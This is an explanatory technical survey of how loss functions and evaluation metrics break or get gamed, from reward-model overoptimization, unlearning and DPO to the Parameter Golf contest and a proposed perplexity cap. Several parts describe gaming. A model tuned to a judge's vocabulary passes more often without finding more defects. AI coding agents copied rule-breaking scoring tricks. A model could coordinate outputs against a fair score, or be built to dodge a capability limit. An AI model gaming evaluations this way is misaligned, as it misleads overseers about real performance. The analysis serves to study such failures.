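Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and the right answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, they catch up after about 7 draws. At 1.25 it takes about 3,000 draws, and at 1.1 about 5 × 10²¹, far too many to make in practice. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong ones often varied more, so the conditions that let wrong answers catch up are common. Yano and colleagues also show that a heavy-tailed score can be safe if right answers dominate the tail.

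Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, study the average amount by which a reward model overrates the response that best-of-n selects. They state that with normal errors this gap grows without bound as n increases. Their proof gives only an upper limit, which grows like √(log n), but a short argument supplies the lower limit. The selected response scores at least as high as the response with the largest error. If true reward lies between 0 and R, the selected response's error is therefore at most R below the largest one. The largest of n normal errors averages close to √(2 ln n) standard deviations when n is large, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses, so the gap grows without bound. The growth is very slow, since √(2 ln n) is 3.7 for a thousand draws, 5.3 for a million and 7.4 for a trillion.

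The gap between score and true reward can grow to infinity without responses getting worse, because the score rises without limit while true reward cannot exceed R. Jain and colleagues add that true reward under best-of-n eventually falls. The result of Gui and colleagues rules this out for independent normal errors, so any fall must come from errors that depend on quality or have heavier tails.

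Selecting answers with a reward model can lower accuracy in practice. Jain and colleagues drew 4,096 candidates per question from the small model Phi-3-Mini and tested four reward models on three sets of questions. Selection raised accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations and lowered it in four. One Llama-based reward model produced both the largest gain, 10.8 per cent on a mathematics test, and the largest loss, 12.7 per cent on mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark.

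Gui and colleagues found harm less often, in data with only 32 responses per question. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model they looked at, the top eighth of responses by score were correct less often than average. All six involved writing code. One used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues had found to be roughly light-tailed on written text. Choosing the best of 32 responses by its score lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points.

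### Bounded metrics that people can game

A limit on the score does not prevent gaming. The Inception Score, an early measure for image generators, runs each image through a classifier with 1,000 categories and computes

exp( average KL divergence between one image's category probabilities and the average over all images )

The Inception Score cannot exceed 1,000 when the classifier has 1,000 categories. A generator can reach that maximum without any variety within a category by repeatedly producing the same 1,000 images, one for each category, as long as the classifier is certain about every one.

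Wahi describes a working system in which an automatic judge checked a model's explanations of the defects it found. Changing the model's prompt made it use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

A limit does remove the reward for cheating rarely. A policy that cheats in one case in a thousand can gain at most 0.001 on a score between 0 and 1, whereas in the heavy-tailed example it gained 1,000. Cheating has to be frequent to raise a bounded score much, so anyone who reads a sample of the outputs has a good chance of seeing it. The shape of the distribution still matters below the limit. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and argue that best-of-n is riskier when many responses crowd near the top. They call this a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues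 use the term differently.

Conversely, an unbounded metric can be safe. Ordinary training on log loss pushes a normalized model away from infinite loss. If an entrant is scored by speedup but can only choose among a few legitimate settings of a serving program, it cannot stop the timer early. The same metric becomes exploitable once the entrant is an agent that can rewrite the server.

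## Training experiments with unbounded losses

Gradient descent can reach a divergent region without finding it by chance if the loss slopes toward that region from the start. The main experiments on this effect date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now obsolete, so they are better evidence of how each loss behaves than of how often current training runs fail.

### Making a model forget

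Developers sometimes want a language model to forget part of its training data, such as private records or copyrighted books. Retraining the model without that data would work but usually costs too much. A common shortcut, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the material to forget. It minimizes

loss = average of log π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the prompt x. This is log loss with its sign reversed, so it has no lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, explain why training doesn't settle down once the model has forgotten an answer. Even when the answer's probability is close to zero, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is still about 1, so every further step changes the model as much as the last.

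They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They started from a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned all 200 and tried to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Ideally, it would then behave like a model that had never seen those authors, so they trained one and tested for statistical differences between the two. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When removing 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent got its best result at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. With 5 or 10 per cent, it never reached 0.05. The model's performance on other tasks soon fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish. Adding a loss term that rewarded the model for keeping its other answers did not prevent the decline in forgetting.

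Their alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, minimizes

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

where π₀ is the answer's probability under the original model and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its slope equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. With β = 1, an answer whose probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value has a weight of 0.002. With β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.67, and as β approaches zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

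NPO has no stopping point either, because its loss keeps falling as π approaches zero, but it moves the model more slowly than gradient ascent does. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. If a step at full weight lowers an answer's log-probability by 1 nat, then 1,000 steps lower it by 1,000 nats under gradient ascent and by 7.6 nats under NPO with β = 1. Another 1,000 steps of NPO lower it by only 0.7 nats more.

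On TOFU, only NPO and its variants passed 0.05 when removing 5 per cent of the authors. At 10 per cent, only NPO with the extra term for other answers did so while largely preserving the model's general performance. After the researchers retuned the weight on that term, the combination worked even at 90 per cent. The comparison used each method's best epoch, which made gradient ascent look better by leaving out its later collapse. But the extra term also contributed to NPO's results. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, perhaps because it helped the model keep writing fluent answers with the wrong facts in them.

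NPO has since become a widely used baseline, according to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025). *BLADE* (2026) uses a loss that does have a stopping point:

loss = max(0, τ log V − H)

Here H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are), V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is a fraction below 1. The loss lies between 0 and τ log V, and its slope is zero once the entropy reaches the target of τ log V. However, the model can reach the target without forgetting. With a vocabulary of 49,152 and τ = 0.5, the target is 5.4 nats. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 6.1 nats, so this part of the training would not change it, even though the right token is still by far the most likely.

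### Preferences that look certain

Many developers train chat models on pairs of responses in which a person has marked one as better. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does this without a separate reward model. For a winning response w and a losing response l, let

h = log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))

which measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the winner. The loss is

−log σ(βh), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

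This loss cannot fall below zero, and it approaches zero only as h goes to infinity. If people prefer the winner 80 per cent of the time, the best value of βh is ln 4, or 1.39. At 99 per cent it is 4.6, and at 100 per cent it is infinite. Datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, which makes every preference look certain. Even with three people, each with an 80 per cent chance of choosing the winner, all three would choose it 51 per cent of the time.

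The constant β is supposed to keep the model close to the original. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that it fails to do this when preferences are certain, because the best policy then gives the losing action zero probability whatever β is. They trained a tiny model to choose among three actions from a dataset in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 steps, DPO chose a almost every time at every regularization strength they tried.

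Their replacement, identity preference optimization or IPO, gives h a finite target:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the role of β. Suppose the model starts out indifferent between two actions and one of them always wins. IPO then gives the winner a probability of 0.51 when τ is 10, 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.99 when τ is 0.1. Under DPO the best probability is 1 in all three cases.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a similar result for larger datasets in which every response appears in only one pair. They add that β can slow the approach to the extreme solution but cannot change where training ends up. A short run may still stop well before the extreme, because the slope of the DPO loss falls to about 1 per cent of its initial value by the time βh reaches 5.

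More worryingly, the preferred response can also become less likely, because the loss depends only on h. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses both start with a probability of one in a thousand, and β is 0.1. If training makes the preferred response ten times more likely and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58. If training instead makes the preferred response a thousand times less likely and the rejected one a billion times less likely, the loss falls to 0.22. The second model has a lower loss even though it has nearly stopped producing either response. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) notes that several teams had seen DPO lower both probabilities. It proposes a variant based on chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does.

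Fisch and colleagues use a toy model that picks each word independently to show where the lost probability can go. If people prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat", training raises the probability of "cat" and lowers that of "dog", because the sentences differ only in that word. Eventually the model writes "cat cat cat". The proof shows that an upper limit on the preferred sentence's probability falls from the first step, but the probability itself can rise for some time. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words that start out equally likely, it rises about 150-fold before falling toward zero.

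The same work tested a remedy on summaries of online posts. The researchers first trained a reward model to serve as the judge and had it relabel all the pairs. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, and compared DPO and IPO with methods that match a second reward model r, trained on the same pairs:

loss = (r(w) − r(l) − βh)²

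Since r is finite, the target for h is also finite. When the longer summary won at most half the time, contrary to the judge's bias toward longer summaries, all the matching methods beat DPO and IPO. The best of these methods generally used five reward models trained on data with different length biases.

Removing the infinite target explains only part of this gain. IPO also has a finite target, but it lost. Fisch and colleagues also tried adding to DPO's loss a penalty that makes the best h finite, and this gave no benefit over matching a reward model. The advantage seems to have come mostly from better targets, including some from reward models with the opposite length bias. On ordinary helpfulness data, the five-model method beat DPO in 49.7 per cent of comparisons and lost in 46.9 per cent, so DPO's infinite target did little visible harm there.

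IPO's single target has its own drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that using the same target gap for every pair pushes too hard on close calls and too little on clear ones. In an example from Fisch and colleagues, the data show that response 3 beats response 2 and that 2 beats 1, and IPO separates 3 from 1 by two units. Adding the observation that 3 also beats 1 shrinks the gap to 1.33 units, although the new evidence supports the same ranking.

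### Networks that predict their own error

A neural network can predict a number together with its own uncertainty about that number. The usual training loss comes from the bell curve's log density:

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true value, μ the prediction and σ the predicted standard deviation. The loss goes to minus infinity if the prediction is exact and σ shrinks to zero, as in the collapse of a mixture model. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found a problem that appears long before that point.

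The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is (μ − y)/σ². If the network has learned to predict its typical error correctly, σ² is about (μ − y)², and the slope is about 1/(μ − y). Points that the network already predicts well therefore affect training more than points it predicts badly. For errors of 0.01 and 0.28, the slopes are 100 and 3.6. Under squared error, they would be 0.01 and 0.28, so the larger error would affect training more.

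The researchers trained networks on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01, which any reasonable network should be able to fit. Under squared error, a network found the best fit in about 100,000 updates. Under the bell-curve loss, it still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million updates, because its early noise estimate for that part was high. The problem then reinforced itself, because as the well-fitted part improved, the relative weight of a point in the badly fitted part fell about a hundredfold. Changing the optimizer or the network's design did not fix this.

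Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. At β = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and at β = 1 the predictions are trained as they would be under squared error. Their recommended starting point is β = 0.5. The prediction errors below are root mean squares, and lower is better.

| Task | Ordinary loss | β = 0.5 | Squared error |
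|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of buildings | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Resistance of yachts | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| Motion of a sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |
| Robot arm moving an object | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 |

The yacht result goes in the opposite direction, though it varied a lot between runs. Squared error had the best accuracy or tied for it on all 12 standard datasets tested, but it gives no estimate of uncertainty. In the sliding-object task, the ordinary loss had led the network to treat a fraction of the data as unpredictable. Those were the most important moments, when physical interactions took place.

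Better predictions sometimes came with worse estimates of uncertainty. On small images of clothing, β = 0.5 cut the prediction error from 0.170 to 0.125 but lowered the average log-likelihood from 1,940 to 1,639. The value of the β-NLL loss is also a poor measure of model quality, since the network's σ rescales it. Seitzer and colleagues therefore advise tracking the ordinary log-likelihood during training.

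### Weather ensembles with a free member

Weather services run a forecast many times with small variations to see how much the outcomes differ. They can train a model to produce such an ensemble by minimizing the CRPS, which for M members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term penalizes members for being far from the truth, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. With few members, the second term is too small on average, so training would favour ensembles with too little spread. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by replacing 2M² with 2M(M − 1).

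*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in the fair CRPS. If all members but one match the observation exactly, the last can take any value without changing the score. With four members, three correct and the fourth off by d degrees, the first term is d/4. The second term, which is subtracted from it, is also d/4, so the score is a perfect zero whether d is 1 or 100.

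*DLESyM-Ocean* (2026) shows that the problem is much more common with two members, because any two members on opposite sides of the truth get a perfect score of zero. If the temperature is 20 degrees, for example, forecasts of −30 and 70 score zero. If both members miss on the same side, the score is the error of the nearer one, and the farther one gets no correction.

Lang and colleagues' "almost fair" CRPS adds a little of the ordinary score:

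almost fair = α × fair + (1 − α) × ordinary

They set α to 0.95. The forecasts of −30 and 70 then receive a loss of 1.25 degrees, and moving any member toward the truth again lowers the loss. They introduced the change partly because they train with 16-bit numbers, whose coarse rounding, which can be in steps of about a thousandth near 1, makes exact matches more likely. The resulting model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, beat the centre's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times. This shows that training on the corrected score works, but not how badly the fair score would have done. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), which uses the same α, and *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) both keep the correction.

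The free member is less dangerous when the members are independent random draws from one forecast distribution. If that distribution is too wide, the two members will sometimes fall on opposite sides of the truth and score zero, but at other times both will miss badly on the same side. On average, the fair score still favours the true distribution. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) stresses that this guarantee does not hold when the members are not independent.

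A model that could coordinate its ensemble members could easily exploit the fair score. Suppose the temperature is normally distributed around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2. Two members drawn independently from that distribution have an average fair score of 1.13. A model that always outputs 14 and 26 scores about 0.002, because the true temperature nearly always lies between them. Its almost fair score is still only about 0.15, compared with 1.16 for the independent pair, so the correction does not stop this exploit. The model of Lang and colleagues avoids it by running each member separately with its own random noise.

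### Rare tokens in sampling and fine-tuning

Rounding can also improve a score by accident. A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in blanks over many steps. Researchers often judged these models by the perplexity of their text, as computed by another language model. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) found that 32-bit arithmetic made the sampling inaccurate and reduced the variety of the text, which improved its perplexity.

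The standard way to sample explains how this can happen. The program adds random noise to the log-probability of each option, including leaving the blank alone, and picks the option with the highest total. The noise is −ln(−ln u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, u typically can't come closer to 1 than 2⁻²⁴, so the noise never exceeds 16.6. If a step fills only one blank in a thousand, a token that should fill one blank in a million has a log-probability of −20.7 at that step, and even the largest possible noise almost never lifts it above leaving the blank alone.

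If 40,000 such tokens each had a probability of one in a million, together they should make up 4 per cent of the text. If the judging model also gives each of them that probability, and the other tokens have an average loss of 3 nats, the correct perplexity is 31. If rounding removes all the rare tokens, the perplexity falls to 20. Researchers selected for this error by preferring methods with lower perplexity, although nobody trained a model to exploit it. With 64-bit numbers the noise can reach about 36.7, which solves the problem at this scale.

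Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers may also give too much influence to tokens the model assigns a low probability. In 2025 Wu and colleagues traced some of fine-tuning's instability to the factor 1/p in the slope of log loss, where p is the model's probability for the token. In their interpretation, fine-tuning resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for reproducing each token, so a token with a probability of one in a million gets a reward of a million.

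The updates are less extreme than that description suggests, because the factor 1/p cancels out in the slope with respect to the logit. A one-in-a-million token therefore moves its logit about twice as much as a token with a probability of one half, not half a million times as much. To fix the problem, Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by its probability. The slope becomes 0.25 for a token with a probability of one half, and one in a million for a one-in-a-million token. This protects the model from odd examples, but it also makes the model very slow to learn anything to which it assigns a very low probability.

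### Failures that a bounded loss would not prevent

Gradient ascent is the clearest case of harm from the divergence itself. If a developer minimized the probability π instead of its logarithm, the loss would be bounded and its slope with respect to the logit would vanish as the model forgot. The TOFU comparison supports this, since gradient ascent and NPO used the same model and data and differed mainly in how the updates shrink. But bounding the loss does not train the model to give a suitable answer instead. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a bounded loss that trains a model to prefer "I don't know" to the answer it should forget, and warns that the model may then give that reply to questions it should still answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) finds similar needless replies with NPO, and a serious loss of general ability.

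In preference training, the infinite target explains why the losing response's probability falls toward zero. A finite target fixes that but doesn't keep the winning response likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between two responses but not how far either drifts from the original model. If the target for h is 2.3, the model can reach it by making the winner ten times more likely, or by making the winner a thousand times less likely and the loser ten thousand times less likely.

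A steep loss is enough to cause the sine-wave failure, which occurred even though noise in the data kept the best possible loss finite. If errors are 0.01 in one part of the wave and 0.28 in another, points in the first part get about 800 times as much weight as points in the second. A minimum σ of 0.001 would change nothing. A minimum of 0.1 would reduce the ratio to 8, but the network could then never output a σ of 0.01, even where its predictions are that accurate.

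The fair CRPS fails without diverging, because it stays constant where it should vary. For the diffusion models, a bounded measure would reduce the false gain but not eliminate it. If the judge averaged token probabilities instead of their logarithms, dropping the rarest 4 per cent of tokens would raise the score by about 4 per cent, whereas it cuts the perplexity by a third.

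## Log loss and perplexity in public use: contests and a proposed cap

Contest rules sometimes reward people for deliberately predicting probabilities near 0 or 1, where the log loss for a wrong prediction grows without bound. Kaggle's March contests on the American college basketball tournament are a long-running example. In 2014, entrants gave a win probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of 68 teams, and Kaggle averaged the log loss over the 63 games of the knockout rounds. More than 400 submissions competed for a grand prize of $15,000, according to *Building an NCAA men's basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014). The games had not yet been played, so entrants could not infer hidden labels from returned scores and could win only through skill, luck and strategy.

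### A prize for first place

Skill alone rarely wins such a contest. If the favourite has a 75 per cent chance in every game, an entrant who knows this has an expected average log loss of 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.060 due to luck. Among hundreds of rivals, somebody with a worse forecast will probably score better by luck. One of the two statisticians who won in 2014 writes in *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament* that even if their model had contained the true probability of every game, they would more likely than not have finished outside the top ten.

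An entrant who wants first place therefore needs to beat their own honest score by some margin, and can buy that margin by treating uncertain games as certain. Let q be the honest probability of each possible set of results, and r its probability under the forecast that the entrant submits. The total log loss then improves by

gain = ln(r / q)

If the honest probabilities are right, the average of r/q is Σ q (r/q) = Σ r, which is at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach e^g no more than a share e^(−g) of the time. So for any submission,

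probability of a gain of g or more ≤ e^(−g)

Declaring games certain reaches this limit exactly. If the chosen results have a joint probability of e^(−g), the entrant gains g whenever they all happen. No milder forecast has a better chance of the same gain, because it leaves some probability on results that would lose the bet anyway.

| Games declared certain | Chance that all come off | Improvement in average log loss over 63 games |
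|---|---|---|
| One even match | 50% | 0.011 |
| Several, jointly 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.037 |
| Several, jointly 1 in 100 | 1% | 0.073 |

In theory, a forecast of 100 per cent that proves wrong has an infinite log loss. Log-loss code commonly clips probabilities at about 10⁻¹⁵, which limits the loss to 34.5 nats, or 0.55 when averaged over 63 games. An entry that would otherwise average 0.55 would end at about 1.10, far worse than the 0.69 that anyone can get by forecasting 50 per cent for every game. But an entrant who only cares about first place loses nothing by finishing last instead of fortieth. One entrant in the women's contest declared Michigan, Michigan State and Buffalo certain to win their first games. The entrant put the chance of all three winning at about 10 per cent and thought those wins might be enough to win prize money.

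That entrant also submitted an ordinary forecast, since Kaggle allowed two entries. An entrant can instead use both entries to remove the risk from the gamble. If one declares a team certain to win an even match and the other declares its opponent certain to win, one entry is sure to improve its score by 0.011 and the other is ruined, but only the better entry matters for a prize. Covering every result of k games this way takes 2^k entries, so a limit on entries also limits how many games an entrant can cover.

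The 2017 winner explicitly planned for the prize. In an interview that *wisdom of week 20* (2017) quotes, the winner describes simulating the tournament and the rival submissions 10,000 times, then looking for the pair of entries most likely to do well. The winner estimated that the honest forecast had a 15 per cent chance of a top-five finish and the optimized pair had a 25 per cent chance. Some of that increase must come from having a second entry. The estimate also depends on the model of the rivals, which the winner had fitted to the 2015 contest. That model predicted the fifth-place score well in both 2016 and 2017, although more entrants did well in 2017 than it predicted.

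### The change to the Brier score

The contest still used log loss when Google Cloud backed it with $100,000 in prizes, as Google's *One Shining AI Moment* announced. By 2023 it had switched to the Brier score, and *Kaggle Competition*, a guide for entrants, describes the same score for 2026. The Brier score limits the penalty for a wrong prediction made with certainty to 1 per game.

Entrants still have a reason to gamble under the Brier score. Declaring an even match certain lowers the total score by 0.25 if the bet succeeds and raises it by 0.75 if it fails. In the example where every favourite has a 75 per cent chance, luck moves the total over 63 games by a standard deviation of 1.72. A successful bet therefore improves the total by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 under log loss. A failed bet worsens it by 0.44 standard deviations, and the entrant can still win, whereas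 under log loss a failed bet ends the entry's chances. *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023* describes overriding the model by hand to push some predictions toward the extremes even under the Brier score, and reports a score of 0.188, against 0.25 for forecasting 50 per cent every time.

Paying entrants in proportion to their scores, instead of by rank, would again give those who want the highest expected payment a reason to report their true probabilities. The Brier score makes this practical because the organizer knows the worst possible score in advance. Under log loss, an entrant who gave zero probability to an event that then happened would owe an infinite sum.

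### Parameter Golf

Unlike the basketball entrants, many entrants in Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026, did not submit real probabilities. The task was to build the best language model whose code and weights together fit in 16 megabytes and which trained in at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors. OpenAI scored entries in bits per byte on 50,000 held-out web documents. Entrants submitted their work as pull requests, or proposed changes, to a public code repository, so anyone could read and rerun a rival's entry.

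The baseline model scored 1.2244. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed 1,810 submissions and put the best verified score at 1.058, 13.6 per cent lower. (A blog history of the contest, also called *Parameter Golf*, gives 1.0565.) Single techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1 per cent. One of the larger early gains came from changing how the test was run, with no change to the model. The baseline cut the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so tokens near the start of a block had almost no context. Sliding the block along 64 tokens at a time gave nearly every token at least 960 tokens of context and lowered the score by 0.032.

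Bits per byte is a ratio, and some entrants worked on how the text becomes tokens. One proposal first converted all text to lower case, which makes it easier to predict. The organizers ruled this illegal because it destroys information the model is supposed to predict. A later entry kept the information by adding special tokens for capital letters, so the original text could be recovered exactly, and that method lasted until the end of the contest.

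### Probabilities that did not sum to one

Tables of word sequences produced far more dramatic scores. In this old technique, a program records which token followed each short sequence of earlier tokens as the model works through the test text. When a sequence recurs, the program raises the probability of the token that followed it last time. The technique can work without cheating because the program learns only from text that the model has already scored.

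The trouble came from how the programs stored their counts. There are far too many sequences for each to have its own counter, so a hash function (a formula that scrambles its input into an address) assigned each one to a slot in a table of fixed size. Unrelated sequences then shared slots. Typically one table counted contexts, another counted contexts together with the next token, and the program estimated

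probability of the next token = (count for context and token) / (count for context)

Suppose the program has recorded 40 million tokens and each table has 4 million slots, so the average slot holds a count of 10. If the program looks up a token that has never followed the current context, it will find a count of about 10 left by other sequences, divide by about 10, and get a probability near 1. It would get about the same answer for every other token. With the baseline's vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the "probabilities" at one position would sum to roughly 1,000.

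The scoring code did not detect this because log loss uses only the value assigned to the token that came next. That value was near 1, so the code recorded almost no loss. An entry that gave equal weight to such a table and its neural network would report at least 0.5 for every correct token. Its loss could not exceed 1 bit per token, or about 0.42 bits per byte at 2.4 bytes per token, regardless of the text or the quality of the network.

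In the example with 4 million slots, dividing the numbers by their total would give each token a probability of about 1 in 1,024. That is a loss of about 10 bits per token, or about 4.17 bits per byte, which is no better than guessing at random. OpenAI's organizers disallowed hashed tables that did not renormalize the model's probabilities.

Other entries broke the same rule in less obvious ways. Several blended a neural network with PPM-D, a classic compression method that predicts one byte at a time, and reported scores between 0.8 and 1.0. The network predicted whole tokens, so the entrants converted its output to bytes by giving each byte of an n-byte token the nth root of the token's probability. Suppose ten four-byte tokens start with the letter t, and the network gives each a probability of 0.01. The chance that the next byte is a t is then 0.1, but the entrants' method gives 3.16,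 because the fourth root of 0.01 is 0.316 and the method adds ten of them. According to the blog history, the correct conversion made the blend worse than the baseline.

Another group of entries used a program that checked the token it was about to predict before deciding whether to offer a hint. The same test also detects this error. For a fixed stretch of earlier text, one can add up the probabilities the program would report if the next token were "the", if it were "cat", and so on through the vocabulary. A program that uses the actual next token to choose its forecast can report a high probability in every case, which makes the total exceed one. After participants removed the parts that looked ahead, the best final model included a corrected version of this method, so word-sequence statistics could help a little when the probabilities were calculated correctly.

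### Entries that claimed to be normalized

Some entrants knew about the problem and said they had solved it. One was Idan3011 (2026), whose entry, *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, went through eleven versions. The first scored 1.1855, the ninth 0.2995 and the tenth 0.2722. For the eleventh, the entrant wrote that the program now looked up all 1,024 tokens at each position and normalized the result to sum to one. The score rose to 0.3922, and the entrant attributed the rise of 0.12 to a "collision premium", the part of the earlier gain that had come from inflated numbers. By this account, the remaining improvement on the network's own score of 1.1478 was real.

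Another participant reran the entry on the same day. The code did fetch the counts for all 1,024 tokens, but it divided the correct token's count by the old context count instead of by the sum of the fetched counts. With the right denominator, the score was 1.5134, worse than the network alone. Idan3011 closed the entry. According to a note now on the entry, the gains came from a denominator error, and the normalized score is between about 1.23 and 1.51.

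Both errors are about the size expected from the arithmetic. The entry gave the table half the weight, so a table that returned about 1 for everything would have produced a score just under 0.42, and the claimed score was 0.39. A normalized table with no predictive information would have wasted half the probability. That adds at most 1 bit per token, which would raise the network's score from 1.15 to about 1.56, and the rerun gave 1.51.

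An entrant's statement that the forecasts are normalized is therefore weak evidence, even when the entrant is trying to be careful. Checking the totals gives much better evidence and takes little work. A checker could pick 500 positions at random and, at each one, add up the program's numbers for every token in the vocabulary. If the totals are wrong at even 1 per cent of positions, the checker has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A contest could also require the program to output its whole list of probabilities before it receives the next token, and have the organizers' code look up the probability of that token.

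Probabilities that sum to slightly more than one are harder to spot and can still decide a leaderboard. Late entries used a larger vocabulary with about 3.7 bytes per token. At that rate, a sum of 1.016 at every position would lower the score by 0.006, as much as all the verified progress in the last eight days of the contest, when the best score fell from 1.064 to 1.058.

### Were the impossible scores leaks?

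Paudel and Sheshappanavar found a valid score for 1,478 submissions. They left 48 that scored below 0.9 out of their analysis because they suspected that test data had leaked into training. The contest did have one documented case of leakage, but its effect was small.

On the last day, several entries beat the valid record of 1.0576 with scores of 1.047 and 1.043. The cause was a data-preparation script that many entrants had copied from one another. The test set was documents 0 to 49,999, but the script started the training data at document 10,000 instead of 50,000, so four-fifths of the test documents were also in the training data.

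| Change | Drop in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Verified progress in the last eight days | 0.006 |
| Four-fifths of the test documents in the training data | 0.011 to 0.015 |
| Scoring each token with more preceding text | 0.032 |
| All verified progress over the contest | 0.166 |
| A hashed table with the wrong denominator | 0.76 |

The leak presumably helped so little because a 16-megabyte model trained for ten minutes cannot memorize much of what it reads. Other kinds of leakage could help more, such as training an entry repeatedly on the test text just before scoring it. But normalization failures produce scores far below 0.9, and participants traced several such scores to them, so these failures probably explain more of the 48 than leaked documents do.

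The diagnosis affects the study's conclusions. A cut-off at 0.9 removes the crudest hashed tables but keeps invalid scores between 0.9 and 1.0, where many of the PPM-D entries landed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that blending in word-sequence statistics was the only technique with a clearly positive gain among competitive submissions. They compare the average scores of submissions with and without each technique, so any remaining invalid entries would exaggerate the benefit of blending. They warn that these comparisons show correlation, not cause. According to the blog history, a large gain was probably never possible, since a good network already assigns high probability to the repeated phrases that a table can predict. The clean table in the final model suggests a real but small gain.

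AI coding agents spread the errors. OpenAI writes in its retrospective, *What Parameter Golf taught us*, that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using them. When an entry outside the rules got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. Hundreds of submissions arrived on some days, and the organizers built an automatic reviewer to flag suspicious ones for a person to check. They also reproduced every record on the main leaderboard. Rerunning an entry catches invented numbers, but a faulty formula gives the same score every time, so someone still had to read the code.

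### Limits on how low perplexity may go

In Parameter Golf, everyone wanted a low loss, and a check on the totals was enough to rule out an impossibly low one. That check does not protect against someone who wants a high loss. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. These limits would give the companies that build the most capable models a reason to want a high loss.

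The measure is a model's average log loss per token after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI calculates it on held-out code from its own software. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to the published models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the AI evaluation organization METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

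A developer near the limit could stop improving its models or make them look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project describe an extreme way to do the second in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as one appears in the test, and it would pass any limit of this kind however capable it was.

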